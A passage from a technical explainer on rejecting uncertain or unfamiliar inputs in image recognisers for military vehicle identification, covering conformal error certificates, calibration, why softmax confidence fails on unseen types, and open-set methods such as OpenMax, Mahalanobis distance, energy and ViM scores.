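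Gogulapati's more recent experiment shows how trying many rules increases the calibration data needed. It covered 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration set size, and required all the error limits to hold together with 95% confidence. Under that requirement, certifying a 5% error rate takes at least 171 accepted images with no errors. With 250 calibration images, the system could meet the target error rate using the confidence score, and it labelled 71% of the test images. No threshold on the distance score met the target, so the result was "not certified" and the system rejected every image. With 1,000 calibration images, the share labelled using the confidence score rose to 85%.

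A certificate of this kind involves three error rates. In the 1,000-image case, the target was 5%, the calculated limit was 4.0%, and the rate on the test images was 2.1%. The limit can be higher than the test rate without the method having failed, because it has to allow for an unlucky calibration set. A builder who compares fewer rules will get a tighter limit.

These procedures limit the error rate but not the number of rejections, so a system that labels almost nothing can satisfy a contract that specifies only an error rate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) certifies the error rate and the number of rejections together.

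Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derived a guarantee for two types from their conformal method, in which the user chooses the rate ε at which the true label may fail its test. An output with both labels always includes the true one and an output with neither never does, so

ε = P(no label) + P(one label) × (error rate of single labels).

Rearranging gives

error rate of single labels = (ε − P(no label)) / P(one label).

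A builder can estimate this formula's value from new images without knowing what they show. Suppose ε is 0.05 and 1,000 new images produce 900 single labels, 80 double labels and 20 empty outputs. The method should fail on about 50 images. The empty outputs account for 20 of those, which leaves about 30 errors among the 900 single labels, or 3.3%.

The formula is exact only if the recogniser learns each true label before it sees the next image. A fielded system usually calibrates once and then runs, and the paper corrects for this by running the system at a stricter setting:

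ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h),

where h is the number of calibration images. To promise that the true label fails its test at most 5% of the time, with 95% confidence, a builder with 1,000 calibration images has to run the system at 1.1%. With 500 images the correction is larger than 5%, and this method can't make the promise at all.

The method also cannot reach every rejection rate. In one of the paper's examples, with a very simple recogniser, no setting produced exactly one label for more than about 40% of the inputs.

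### The assumption behind the guarantees

All of these guarantees assume that inputs in the field come from the same distribution as the calibration images. (Conformal prediction requires slightly less: that every ordering of the inputs is equally likely.) Objects of unseen types violate this assumption because no calibration image shows them. The assumption can also fail when every object is of a known type.

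A thousand radar images of ten vehicles are much weaker evidence than a thousand images of different vehicles, because a classifier's decisions on images of the same vehicle from the same pass tend to be right or wrong together. The binomial formula treats every image as independent, so repeated images make its limit too optimistic.

A change in how common the types are can also make a label less reliable. The toy recogniser learned from equal numbers of tanks and trucks, and at a threshold of 0.95 about 0.35% of its "tank" labels are wrong. If it is used where only one vehicle in ten is a tank, and the measurements of each type stay the same, 3% of its "tank" labels are wrong. If one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, the figure is 26%. The error rate over all labels stays at 0.35% because the recogniser makes the same share of errors on each type. A guarantee on the overall rate would therefore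 still hold even when a crew acting on "tank" labels would be wrong a quarter of the time.

If the builder knows the new proportions, they can correct for them by adding the logarithm of the new truck-to-tank ratio to the log-odds. With nine trucks per tank, the log-odds become 4x + 2.2 and the rejected band moves to between −1.29 and 0.19. The recogniser then reports a tank only on stronger evidence than before.

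### Signs of a badly set threshold

Under Chow's rule, the chance that a borderline label is wrong equals the cost of a rejection, c, when the threshold is right. To check this with c = 0.05, an analyst could establish the true identity of 200 objects whose confidence was just above 0.95. About 10 of the labels should be wrong, though chance could normally produce anything from 4 to 16. Thirty errors would mean that the threshold is too low or the recogniser is overconfident. Only one or two would probably mean that the system is rejecting labels worth having.

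The same check is worth repeating for each target type. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that using a single threshold assumes that confidence is equally reliable everywhere, and that separate thresholds can do better when accuracy differs between classes or some errors are more serious than others. But each separate threshold needs its own calibration images, and there are few of these for rare types. A builder may have to choose between a shared threshold that works poorly for a rare launcher and a separate one set using a few dozen images.

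Some thresholds meet an error target only because the network would meet it without rejecting anything. Gogulapati's certificates included a 10% target, but the network misclassified only 7.1% of the test images when it rejected none, so meeting that target showed little about the threshold. A system that rejects everything makes no errors, but its error rate is undefined because it classifies nothing. A test report should therefore give the error rate with no rejections, the error rate at the chosen threshold, and the coverage.

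Once the system is in use, the rejection rate is the easiest figure to monitor because it needs no true labels. If the toy recogniser began to reject 25% of its inputs instead of 10%, something about the sensor or the targets would have changed. A steady rate is weaker evidence that the labels are still reliable. When tanks became rare in the example above, the rejection rate stayed at exactly 10% while the "tank" labels became unreliable.

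## Why a confidence threshold accepts unseen types

Even a confidence threshold of 0.99 rejects only measurements between −1.15 and 1.15 in the toy example. The unseen vehicle at x = 8 lies far outside that band, so the recogniser classifies it as a truck.

### The calculation at x = 8

The log-odds of a truck against a tank are 4x, which is 32 at x = 8. This corresponds to odds of about 79 trillion to one, and the confidence is

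1 / (1 + exp(−32)) ≈ 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

An average truck measures x = 2, has log-odds of 8 and gets a confidence of 0.9997. The recogniser therefore gives the unseen vehicle a higher confidence than it gives an average truck, although the vehicle lies six standard deviations from the truck average.

At x = 8, the truck curve has a height of 6 × 10⁻⁹, about 66 million times lower than its peak. The tank curve is lower still, at 8 × 10⁻²³. Confidence depends only on the ratio of the two heights, so it is high even though both are tiny.

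For any number of types, adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The earlier image had scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and a confidence of 0.66. Subtracting 10 from each score gives −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9, with the same confidence. If the scores are logarithms of densities, the lower set describes an input whose density is about 22,000 times lower under every known type.

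A threshold strict enough to reject the unseen vehicle at x = 8 would also reject every measurement between −8 and 8, and any looser threshold would accept that vehicle. Only about one known vehicle in a billion falls outside that range, so with the strict threshold the system would label almost nothing.

Builders usually choose a much looser threshold. According to *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the most popular method in open-set recognition sets the threshold at the lowest confidence found on data of known types. In the toy example, the lowest confidence among 1,000 known vehicles would typically be about 0.51, and a threshold there rejects almost nothing. The paper adds that training on known types alone does nothing to hold down confidence on other types, so an unseen type with features similar to those of a known type can also get a high confidence.

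### Neural networks far from their training data

A neural network's log-odds do not follow a straight line as the toy recogniser's do, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common kind, the ReLU network, behaves like the toy when the input is far enough from the training data. A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every type's score is a linear function of the input.

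The proof starts with almost any input x and multiplies it by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the line eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region the score of type *k* is

s_k = α (v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are constants. The type with the largest slope, v_k · x, takes the lead, and its lead over every other type grows in proportion to α. The softmax turns a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1. The theorem requires only that no two types have identical slopes v_k in the region, and Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

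They also multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers.

The theorem does not directly cover real images, because their pixel values have a maximum and cannot be scaled up without limit. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled-up noise images to the permitted range, the ordinary networks still gave at least 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%.

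Their results on ordinary unseen images were more mixed. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on known classes and 80% on house numbers, which it had never seen. The confidence scores overlapped so much that a threshold accepting 95% of the known images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. For the digit network, a threshold set the same way accepted only 0.3% of greyscale photographs but 37% of handwritten letters. This is the familiar gap between near and far unseen types, since letters resemble digits much more closely than photographs do.

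Other designs avoid high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that if each score is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples, the class probabilities become nearly equal far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to ReLU networks and proves that this class comes to dominate as an input moves away from the data. Both guarantees concern distant inputs, so they offer little assurance about a new tank that resembles an old one. Near-equal probabilities also don't show why an input was rejected. A two-type recogniser with fading terms would report a confidence near 0.5 both at x = 0, where the types mix, and at x = 8, where neither fits.

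### Ambiguous digits and unseen clothing

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that covers both reasons to withhold a label, ambiguity and novelty. The researchers trained three networks on handwritten digits, including many that were deliberately made to resemble more than one digit. The unseen inputs were small pictures of clothing. The researchers gave each image two scores. The first was the entropy of its type probabilities, which, like confidence, only compares known types with one another. The second was feature density, an estimate of how many training images lie near the image in the network's feature space.

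| Network | Calibration error | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small, early design) | 2.2% | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 2.1% | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18, with a limit on how far it can distort distances | 2.3% | 83.0% | 99.9% |

The entropy was high for ambiguous digits, as it should be. For clothing it ranged from low to high and overlapped heavily with that of the ambiguous digits, so a threshold that withheld the clothing would have withheld many digits as well. Feature density separated the two sets almost perfectly in the third network but did worse than entropy in the first, so replacing confidence with a density score does not guarantee better results.

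The problem is partly hidden on cleaner test sets. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, switching from entropy to feature density (and adding the limit on distortion) raised the AUROC only from 94.4% to 97.9% on house numbers, and from 89.4% to 91.3% on photographs of other classes. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that such curated sets contain few ambiguous images. High entropy is then a fair sign of an unseen type, because known images rarely produce it. Field imagery contains many blurred and half-hidden known vehicles, so the digit test is more realistic in this respect.

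They also explain why one network's confidence on an unseen type is partly a matter of chance. Suppose a builder trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. Then

entropy of the average = disagreement among the networks + average entropy of the individual networks.

The entropy of the networks' average prediction can be the same for an ambiguous image and an unseen object. The networks agree that two types are about equally likely for the ambiguous image, but for the unseen object some are sure of "tank" and others of "truck". The disagreement term is larger for the unseen object, so the individual entropies must be lower on average, and at least one network must be more certain about the unseen object than about the ambiguous image. A builder who fields a single network could end up with that one. Retraining it may also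 change which unseen types pass the threshold, even if accuracy on known types stays the same.

Confusing the two reasons for rejection wastes analysts' time when they label rejected images for retraining. Mukhoti and colleagues simulated this with a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, adding five labelled images at a time to a training set of 20. Accuracy peaked at 50% when they chose images by entropy, but reached 70% with 240 training images when they chose by feature density. Choosing images with high entropy kept selecting digits that had no clear answer, so labelling them would have taught the network little.

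### Why calibration does not help

The toy recogniser is already perfectly calibrated on known types because its probabilities come from the true curves. It assumes that every object is a tank or a truck, and under that assumption its answer at x = 8 is correct, because the object is almost certainly a truck. Calibration images cannot reveal that the assumption is false, since they all show tanks or trucks.

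Temperature scaling lowers the confidence at x = 8, but it also lowers the confidence for real trucks. A temperature of 10 would reduce the log-odds at x = 8 from 32 to 3.2 and the confidence to 0.96. An average truck's log-odds would fall from 8 to 0.8, and its confidence to 0.69. With two types, temperature scaling never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so if the builder resets the threshold to restore the old coverage, the system rejects exactly the same inputs as before. In the ReLU theorem, confidence still approaches 1 at a higher temperature, only more slowly. The three networks in the digit experiment had calibration errors of about 2%, but their entropies still overlapped on clothing.

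Unseen types can also raise the error rate far above the level that calibration seemed to guarantee. Suppose 1,000 objects include 100 of the unseen type at x = 8, and the threshold is 0.95. The recogniser labels about 810 of the 900 tanks and trucks and gets 3 wrong. It also wrongly labels all 100 unseen vehicles. The error rate among labelled objects rises from 0.35% to about 11%, and the share of objects it rejects falls slightly.

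### High confidence on unseen aircraft variants

In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) studied unseen types that closely resemble known ones, such as an unfamiliar aircraft variant that looks like a C-47 transport. They used photographs of 100 known and 100 unseen bird species, and of 50 known and 50 unseen aircraft variants. They also used 500 known classes from ImageNet, a large public image collection, with 49,000 images of unseen classes chosen to resemble the known ones. In the main experiments, they trained only a simple linear classifier on top of a fixed encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features.

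They argue that the most harmful false acceptances are those with high confidence, because people and other systems may act on such labels without a review. They therefore measured

high-confidence false acceptance = (accepted unseen images with confidence of at least 0.9) / (all unseen images with confidence of at least 0.9).

On the bird images, the confidence threshold accepted 16.3% of all unseen images, but 44.2% of those the model classified with at least 0.9 confidence. The threshold must have been stricter than 0.9, because a lower one would have accepted all of these high-confidence images.

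On the aircraft, Chen and colleagues compared an older encoder, ResNet50, with DINOv2, a stronger one that learned its features without labels. With DINOv2, the share of known images that the system accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10.1% to 49.5%, but high-confidence false acceptance also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%. The pattern was the same with an alternative score called energy, where false acceptance rose from 92.8% to 98.2%.

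The experiment shows that the problem remained even with much better features. With DINOv2, the system accepted 31.1% of all unseen aircraft images. These all had a confidence above 0.9 and made up 86.9% of the high-confidence group, so about 36% of all unseen aircraft images must have had a confidence of at least 0.9. The comparison does not prove that a better encoder makes the problem worse, because each system used its default threshold and the two rejected different shares of known images. The older encoder's 10.1% suggests that its system rejected or mislabelled nearly everything. The set of high-confidence unseen images also changes with the encoder.

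### Checking the proposed type

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose checking whether an image resembles the training images of the type the classifier predicts. The check makes four comparisons in feature space. The first compares the distance from the image to the nearest training images of the predicted type with a limit set separately for each type. The second divides that distance by the distance to the nearest other type. The third measures what share of the image's nearest neighbours belong to the predicted type. The fourth measures how much closer the image is to the centre of that type than to the next nearest centre.

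Each comparison gives a strength between 0 and 1, and the local risk is one minus the weakest of them, so a single bad failure is enough to cause suspicion. The method then adds a residual risk, which measures how far the image's features depart from the main directions of variation among all known images:

total risk = α × local risk + (1 − α) × residual risk.

The system accepts the suggested label if the total risk is below a threshold. It sets the threshold and the weight α using only known images. The weight was 0.8 for birds, 0.6 for aircraft and 0.2 for the ImageNet classes, whose clusters overlap more.

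In the toy example, x = 8 would pass the neighbour count because its closest neighbours would all be trucks. It would fail the distance check because the nearest truck is several standard deviations away. The aircraft results also suggest that the distance check is essential. High-confidence false acceptance was 24.1% with the four comparisons alone and 61.9% without the distance check, although the version without it also rejected slightly fewer known images.

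To compare the methods fairly, Chen and colleagues reset every threshold so that each method rejected the same share of known images. The table includes ViM, an existing score that also uses the residual. The last three columns show high-confidence false acceptance.

| Images | Known images rejected | Confidence | ViM | Class-by-class check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 26.1% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
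| Aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet classes | 23.8% | 84.7% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

The class-by-class check did best on all three sets, but ViM already achieved most of the gain on aircraft and ImageNet. ViM also accepted slightly fewer unseen aircraft overall, 7.8% against 8.8%. On the ImageNet classes, a simple score that used only the residual reached 32.3%, slightly better than the full method.

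The full method also withheld a label from 698 of 1,000 known aircraft images, and it labelled 270 correctly and 32 wrongly. At the same rejection rate, the confidence threshold labelled 295 correctly and only 7 wrongly. The threshold was therefore much better at withholding labels from known aircraft that the classifier had confused with one another, though it was much worse at withholding them from unseen variants. Replacing one test with the other would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

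Three of the four comparisons also measure the suggested type against its rivals, so they react to ambiguity as well as novelty. An operator could not tell which of the two caused a rejection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate an unseen type from a known one if their features fully overlap. They also cannot prove that the rule for choosing α is the best, because the right weight depends on types that nobody has yet observed.

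### The case for confidence

Confidence does better overall than these failures suggest. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared it with scores from several research fields on six main image sets. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted images averaged over all thresholds. No other published score beat confidence across all the tests. Confidence, or its average over repeated runs of the network, was best or close to best on every test except those with new classes.

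For one vision transformer trained on photographs of 100 classes, confidence had a lower average error rate than a feature-distance score on images of known classes, 1.4% against 2.1%. The distance score did better on unseen classes from a similar set of photographs, 21.9% against 23.8%. Confidence did slightly better on house numbers, which look nothing like the training photographs, 45.6% against 47.0%.

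Jaeger and colleagues also trained networks to name broad groups and tested them on members of those groups that were missing from training. Labelling a new variant of a known tank as that tank is a similar task. The confidence score had an average error rate of 7.0%, compared with 15.8% for the distance score. The distance score did badly because it ranked many unfamiliar but correctly labelled images below wrongly labelled ones. This is a good reason to keep the confidence test in a system that has to label new variants.

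The benchmark deliberately rewards a score for catching any wrong label, whatever the cause. Jaeger and colleagues argue that this is what users want, and that novelty tests receive too much credit for flagging unusual images that the classifier labels correctly. The argument is sound for known types in new conditions, but it doesn't make confidence a good novelty test. For new classes, their results favour other scores in several cases. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also found that no advanced score consistently beat confidence at catching errors on known types, and treated catching these errors as a separate task from detecting unfamiliar inputs.

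Some of the poor results for confidence come from rounding. Computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, which rounds a confidence very close to 1 to exactly 1. In the toy example this happens from about x = 4.3 upwards, so the unseen vehicle at x = 8 would tie with the most extreme 1% of trucks. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that 64-bit arithmetic raised the chance of ranking a wrong label below a correct one from 86% to 95%. The fix is easy and worth making, but in the toy example it would only break the tie by ranking the unseen vehicle above those trucks.

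Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) provide the strongest evidence that confidence can also detect unseen classes, in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained three methods, including a plain confidence threshold, on standard image sets with some classes held back. Accuracy on known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for detecting unseen ones. Among networks of many designs trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unseen classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

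Improving the classifier's ordinary training, with longer runs and more varied images, raised the AUROC of confidence from 57.7% to 82.7% on a set with 20 known and 180 unseen classes. This was higher than the published results for two purpose-built methods. Using the largest raw score, before the softmax, raised it only to 83.0%. Many apparent advances in open-set recognition may therefore have come from better classifiers rather than better tests for novelty.

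Vaze and colleagues suggest that the correlation arises because more accurate networks tend to be better calibrated, which makes low confidence a better sign that something is wrong. But this explanation holds only if unseen classes produce low confidence, and calibration on known classes cannot ensure that.

### Where the unseen types fall

The toy example can produce both the correlation and the failure, depending on where the unseen type lies. Suppose unseen vehicles follow the same bell curve as tanks and trucks but average zero, midway between them. A threshold of 0.95 then rejects 54% of them, and the AUROC of confidence is 86%. A better feature might move the average tank to −3 and the average truck to 3. Accuracy on known types would rise from 97.7% to 99.9%, and the AUROC from 86% to 97%, as the correlation predicts.

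If the average unseen vehicle measures 8 instead, the AUROC is close to zero with either feature, far worse than guessing, because nearly every unseen vehicle gets a higher confidence than nearly every known one. Better accuracy on tanks and trucks helps only if unseen types fall between them. Vaze and colleagues cite earlier findings that unseen images tend to produce weaker features than known ones, which would place many of them towards the middle. This may be why confidence does respectably on many benchmarks. However, only certain networks and image sets show this tendency, and an unseen vehicle can have more of a distinguishing feature than any known type.

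Vaze and colleagues also used 50 known variants from the aircraft photographs, and trained their network on them. The largest raw score then had an AUROC of 90.7% on unseen variants that shared few visual attributes with the known ones and 82.3% on more similar variants. With a fixed encoder and a linear classifier, Chen and colleagues obtained only 56.5% for the same score and 64.8% for confidence. Training the features on the known variants probably accounts for much of the difference, but the comparison is rough because the networks differed in other ways too. Even at 82.3%, the unseen aircraft gets the higher score in about one in six pairs of an unseen and a known aircraft, and Vaze and colleagues warn against relying exclusively on such models in practice.

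Later studies support both sides. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) tested classifiers of epileptic seizures on brain recordings. Their accuracy on known types was only 55–74%. Confidence separated unseen types from known ones with an AUROC of 55%, barely better than guessing, and an energy score reached 64%. The study attributes part of this weakness to the classifier, in line with the correlation. But *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) shows that an accurate classifier is not enough to detect unseen types reliably. Its networks were 97–99% accurate on known plankton classes before any rejection. With purpose-built open-set methods and a separate threshold for each class, they recognised only 59–80% of images of unknown classes as unknown, and accuracy on known classes fell to 92–95%.

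Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, concede that confidence remains highly competitive on benchmarks but argue that larger networks or more data will not fix its failures. A classifier trained only to separate trucks from cars may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish the two vehicles. Scores based on a network's features can fail for the same reason. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a distance score had an AUROC of only 54%, because the network had never needed to tell cats from dogs and their features overlapped heavily. Similarly, if a label list contains only one tracked vehicle, a classifier may learn to identify it by its tracks alone and then give its label to other tracked vehicles with high confidence.

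## Choosing a score that measures unfamiliarity

A confidence threshold fails at x = 8 because confidence depends only on which type fits better. A novelty score has to measure how well even the best type fits. In the toy example, the distance to the nearest type average is enough:

novelty score = min(|x + 2|, |x − 2|).

Both types have a standard deviation of 1, so the score is in standard deviations, and the recogniser can reject any input that scores above 3. It then rejects the unseen vehicle at x = 8, which scores 6. It accepts the ambiguous object at x = 0.3, which scores 1.7, although there is a 23% chance that it is a tank. It also accepts the decoy at x = 2.1, which scores 0.1 and is closer to the average truck than 92% of real trucks are. Among known inputs, it rejects only trucks above 5 and tanks below −5, about 0.1% of the total.

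Real recognisers use hundreds of features, and the builder has to estimate their averages and spreads from training images. Published unfamiliarity scores differ mainly in whether they use the features, the recogniser's raw scores or the image itself, and in what they compare these with.

### Limiting how far a label reaches

Scheirer and colleagues turned their idea of open space risk into a method called the 1-vs-Set machine. It starts from a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the plane that leaves the widest gap between them. The method adds a second, parallel plane on the far side of the class, so that the label covers a slab instead of half of all space. As Geng and colleagues set it out, the main part of the penalty for open space is

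w/s + s/w,

where w is the width of the slab and s is the width that the training examples need. The sum is smallest when the two are equal. It rises if the slab is too wide, which claims empty space, or too narrow, which cuts off known examples. Further terms let the builder adjust the margins. In the toy example, 500 trucks would span roughly −1 to 5, so a slab fitted to them leaves out the vehicle at x = 8.

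With one feature, a slab is an interval, but with two or more it extends without limit in every direction parallel to its planes. A vehicle with an extreme value of the second feature can therefore still fall inside. *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images* (2015) examined such slabs on thermal images. Geng and colleagues point out that the risk of accepting unfamiliar targets remains because the space for each known class is unbounded.

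Later methods closed the region off. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) gives the definition they use, in which open space is everything outside balls of a fixed radius around the training examples. The probability of a label then has to fall as an input moves away from those examples. The Weibull-calibrated SVM, or W-SVM, applies this in two stages. A first SVM, trained on one type alone, rejects the input if its probability of belonging is below 0.001. A second SVM estimates the probability that the input belongs with the type and the probability that it does not belong with the others, and multiplies the two. The system accepts the label if the product reaches a second threshold, for which the recommended value is half the "openness" of the problem:

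openness = 1 − √(2 × training types / (training types + test types)).

With 10 known types and 5 unseen ones in the test, openness is 0.11 and the threshold is 0.05. With 90 unseen types, openness rises to 0.57 and the threshold to 0.29. Geng and colleagues object that the builder usually doesn't know the openness, and that a single threshold may not suit types with different spreads.

*Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) proved more generally that a threshold on any non-negative combination of functions that decrease with distance can limit open space risk. This covers rules based on the distance to a class average, which are easier to update than SVMs when a new type is added. *Open-Set Support Vector Machines* (2016) states that most earlier work on open-set recognition did not use a suitable open-set test. Zhao and colleagues report that methods of this generation often perform poorly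 when there are many features.

The proofs limit the volume of space assigned to a label but not the false acceptance rate, because unseen types, such as the decoy at x = 2.1, can fall outside open space.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult brought these ideas to neural networks in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015). Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax at the end of a trained network and needs no retraining. The builder first calibrates it on the training images:

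1. Run the images through the network and keep those it labels correctly.
2. For each type, average the lists of raw scores. The result is the type's mean activation vector.
3. Measure the distance from each image's scores to the mean for its type.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest of those distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.

The fit relies on extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in a big sample tend to follow one of a few standard curves, however the other values are distributed. The builder can therefore model a type's most distant examples without modelling the rest. The fitted curve gives F_k(d), the probability that an input at distance d from the mean of type *k* is an outlier for that type.

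When a new image arrives, OpenMax ranks the types by score and reduces the scores of the top α types. The weight for the type in rank *i* is

w_i = 1 − ((α − i) / α) × F_i(d_i).

Each revised score is w_i × s_i, and the amounts removed add up to the score of a new class, "unknown":

s_unknown = Σ_i s_i (1 − w_i).

A softmax over all the scores then gives the probabilities. (The published algorithm has the term exp(−…) where the accompanying text calls for the cumulative distribution F. Taken literally, it would lower the scores of typical inputs and spare distant ones, so a builder should follow the text.)

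The image scores 2.0 for tank, 1.0 for truck and 0.1 for launcher, and α is 3. Suppose that tanks usually score about 9, so the image is unusual for a tank (F = 0.9), and that it is also unusual for a truck (F = 1). The weights are 0.4 for tank and 0.67 for truck, which lower their scores to 0.8 and 0.67. The launcher score stays at 0.1, and "unknown" scores 1.53. The probability of "unknown" is then 0.47, against 0.22 for tank, so the system rejects the image. If tanks usually had scores close to this image's, F for tank might be 0.1. The probability of tank would then be 0.58, and the image would keep its label. An ordinary softmax gives tank a confidence of 0.66 in both cases.

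OpenMax also rejects an image if its highest probability is below a second threshold. Bendale and Boult kept this test because an unseen class that resembles a known one may have a score pattern too close to the known class's mean to be detected by distance. Their example is an unfamiliar kind of shark, and a new variant of a known tank poses the same problem.

OpenMax was tested on a network that classified about 57% of images correctly across 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test set held 50,000 images of those classes, 15,000 of unseen classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, generated by computer to get high scores while looking like nothing recognisable. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best confidence threshold, or 4.3% of the total. However, half of the images to be rejected were fooling images, which OpenMax was very good at rejecting, so the overall gain is weaker evidence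 of how well it rejects new objects.

OpenMax stores only one list of mean scores and three Weibull parameters per type, but its settings are hard to choose. Bendale and Boult tuned them with a sample of unseen images. Fitting the curve to more than 20 distances caught more unseen and fooling images but lowered performance on known ones. One mean per type may also be too simple for a vehicle whose appearance changes with viewing angle. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* still used OpenMax in 2025. For radar images, *Open set recognition in SAR images using the Openmax approach* analysed when OpenMax rejects known types and accepts unseen ones, and proposed an extension. Oveis, Giusti and colleagues also proposed an extension in *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images*. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes that OpenMax does not improve the features themselves,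 a limit that applies to every score added after training.

### Distance in feature space

The raw scores compress an image into one number per type. The layer before them usually holds hundreds of features and may keep information that the scores lose. The Mahalanobis distance extends the three-standard-deviation rule to this layer:

d_k² = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k),

where z is the image's list of features, μ_k is the average list for type *k*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The novelty score is the smallest d_k. With one feature and a standard deviation of 1, it is exactly the toy rule. With several, it can also flag unusual combinations. If length and width rise together among known vehicles, a long, narrow vehicle gets a high score even though its length and width are each ordinary.

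To set up the method, the builder runs the training images through the network, averages the features for each type, and estimates one covariance matrix from the deviations around those averages. For 10 types and 512 features, the averages and the matrix take up about one megabyte. The method assumes that the features of each type form a single cloud, with the same shape for every type, which may be false for a radar target seen from every side.

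A nearest-neighbour score does not make that assumption. It measures the distance from the new image to its closest training image, or to the fifth or tenth closest so that a single mislabelled example matters less. The system must store the features of every training image, which takes about 200 megabytes for 100,000 images with 512 features each. Rainey and colleagues used this kind of test on simulated radar images, and it flagged as unfamiliar many known vehicles that the network could still label.

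Geng and colleagues describe a nearest-neighbour rule that divides the distance to the closest training example by the distance to the closest example of any other class, and rejects the input if the ratio is too near 1. This is mostly a test for ambiguity. Applied to the type averages in the toy example, the ratio is 1.7/2.3 = 0.74 at x = 0.3 and 6/10 = 0.6 at x = 8, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject the ambiguous object and accept the unseen vehicle. The ratio does approach 1 very far away, but beyond the truck average, this threshold rejects nothing until x passes 11.

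The Extreme Value Machine, also in the survey by Geng and colleagues, fits a separate Weibull curve for each training example. It halves the distances between that example and the nearest examples of other classes, then fits the curve to the results. The curve gives the probability that a new input belongs with the example, which falls with distance. The method therefore accepts inputs from a wider region around a known type when no other known type is similar to it. If the only launcher among the known types looks unlike everything else, the method may accept a wide range of new vehicles as launchers.

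Any distance score can become worse at detecting unseen vehicles as features are added. Suppose the toy sensor measures 99 more features, on which every vehicle, known or unseen, follows the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance from a known vehicle to its type average is now about 100, and a threshold that rejects only 0.1% of known vehicles has to be about 148. Unseen vehicles that average x = 8 still differ by six standard deviations on the first feature, but this adds only 36 to their squared distance. The rule now catches about a quarter of them, compared with nearly all when it used x alone.

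### Maximum logit and energy

The raw scores of a network are also called logits. The simplest way to use them is to take the largest one before the softmax, and to treat a low value as a sign of novelty. The energy score uses all of them:

energy = −log Σ_j exp(s_j).

A higher energy means a less familiar input. For scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the energy is −2.42. Subtracting 10 from each score raises the energy to 7.58 but leaves the confidence at 0.66. Both methods use the overall level of the scores, which the softmax discards, and neither needs stored data beyond a threshold.

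They work if that level is related to familiarity. When the toy recogniser's scores are the logarithms of the two densities, the energy is 0.9 for an average truck, 2.1 at x = 0.3 and 18.9 for the unseen vehicle at x = 8. A threshold of 5 therefore rejects only the unseen vehicle. But scores of 2x for truck and −2x for tank produce exactly the same probabilities, and they give an energy of −4 for an average truck and −16 for the unseen vehicle, which makes the unseen vehicle look much more familiar than the truck. Standard training compares only the probabilities with the labels, so it does not favour the first set of scores over the second.

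On photographs, replacing confidence with raw scores brings modest gains at best. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with each threshold set to accept 95% of known images. Confidence, maximum logit, energy and entropy all had average false acceptance rates above 60%. On one unseen class, striped textures, these scores did no better than guessing.

Known images that contain objects from several classes have high uncertainty because more than one label is right. When all the known images in a test were of this kind, the AUROC for telling them apart from images of unseen classes was only about 60%. A radar image of a tank parked beside a truck could likewise be mistaken for something new, even though both vehicles are known.

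### Residuals and reconstruction error

Features of known images usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose every known vehicle is about three times as long as it is wide. If we plot length against width, the known vehicles lie close to a line. A vehicle well off the line doesn't fit the pattern, even if its size is near the average. The component of its features perpendicular to the line is its residual.

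Virtual-logit Matching, or ViM, combines this residual with the raw scores. The builder uses principal component analysis to find the main directions of variation in the training features, and measures r, the length of whatever part of a new feature list lies outside them. ViM multiplies r by a constant, a, and treats the product as the score of one extra class:

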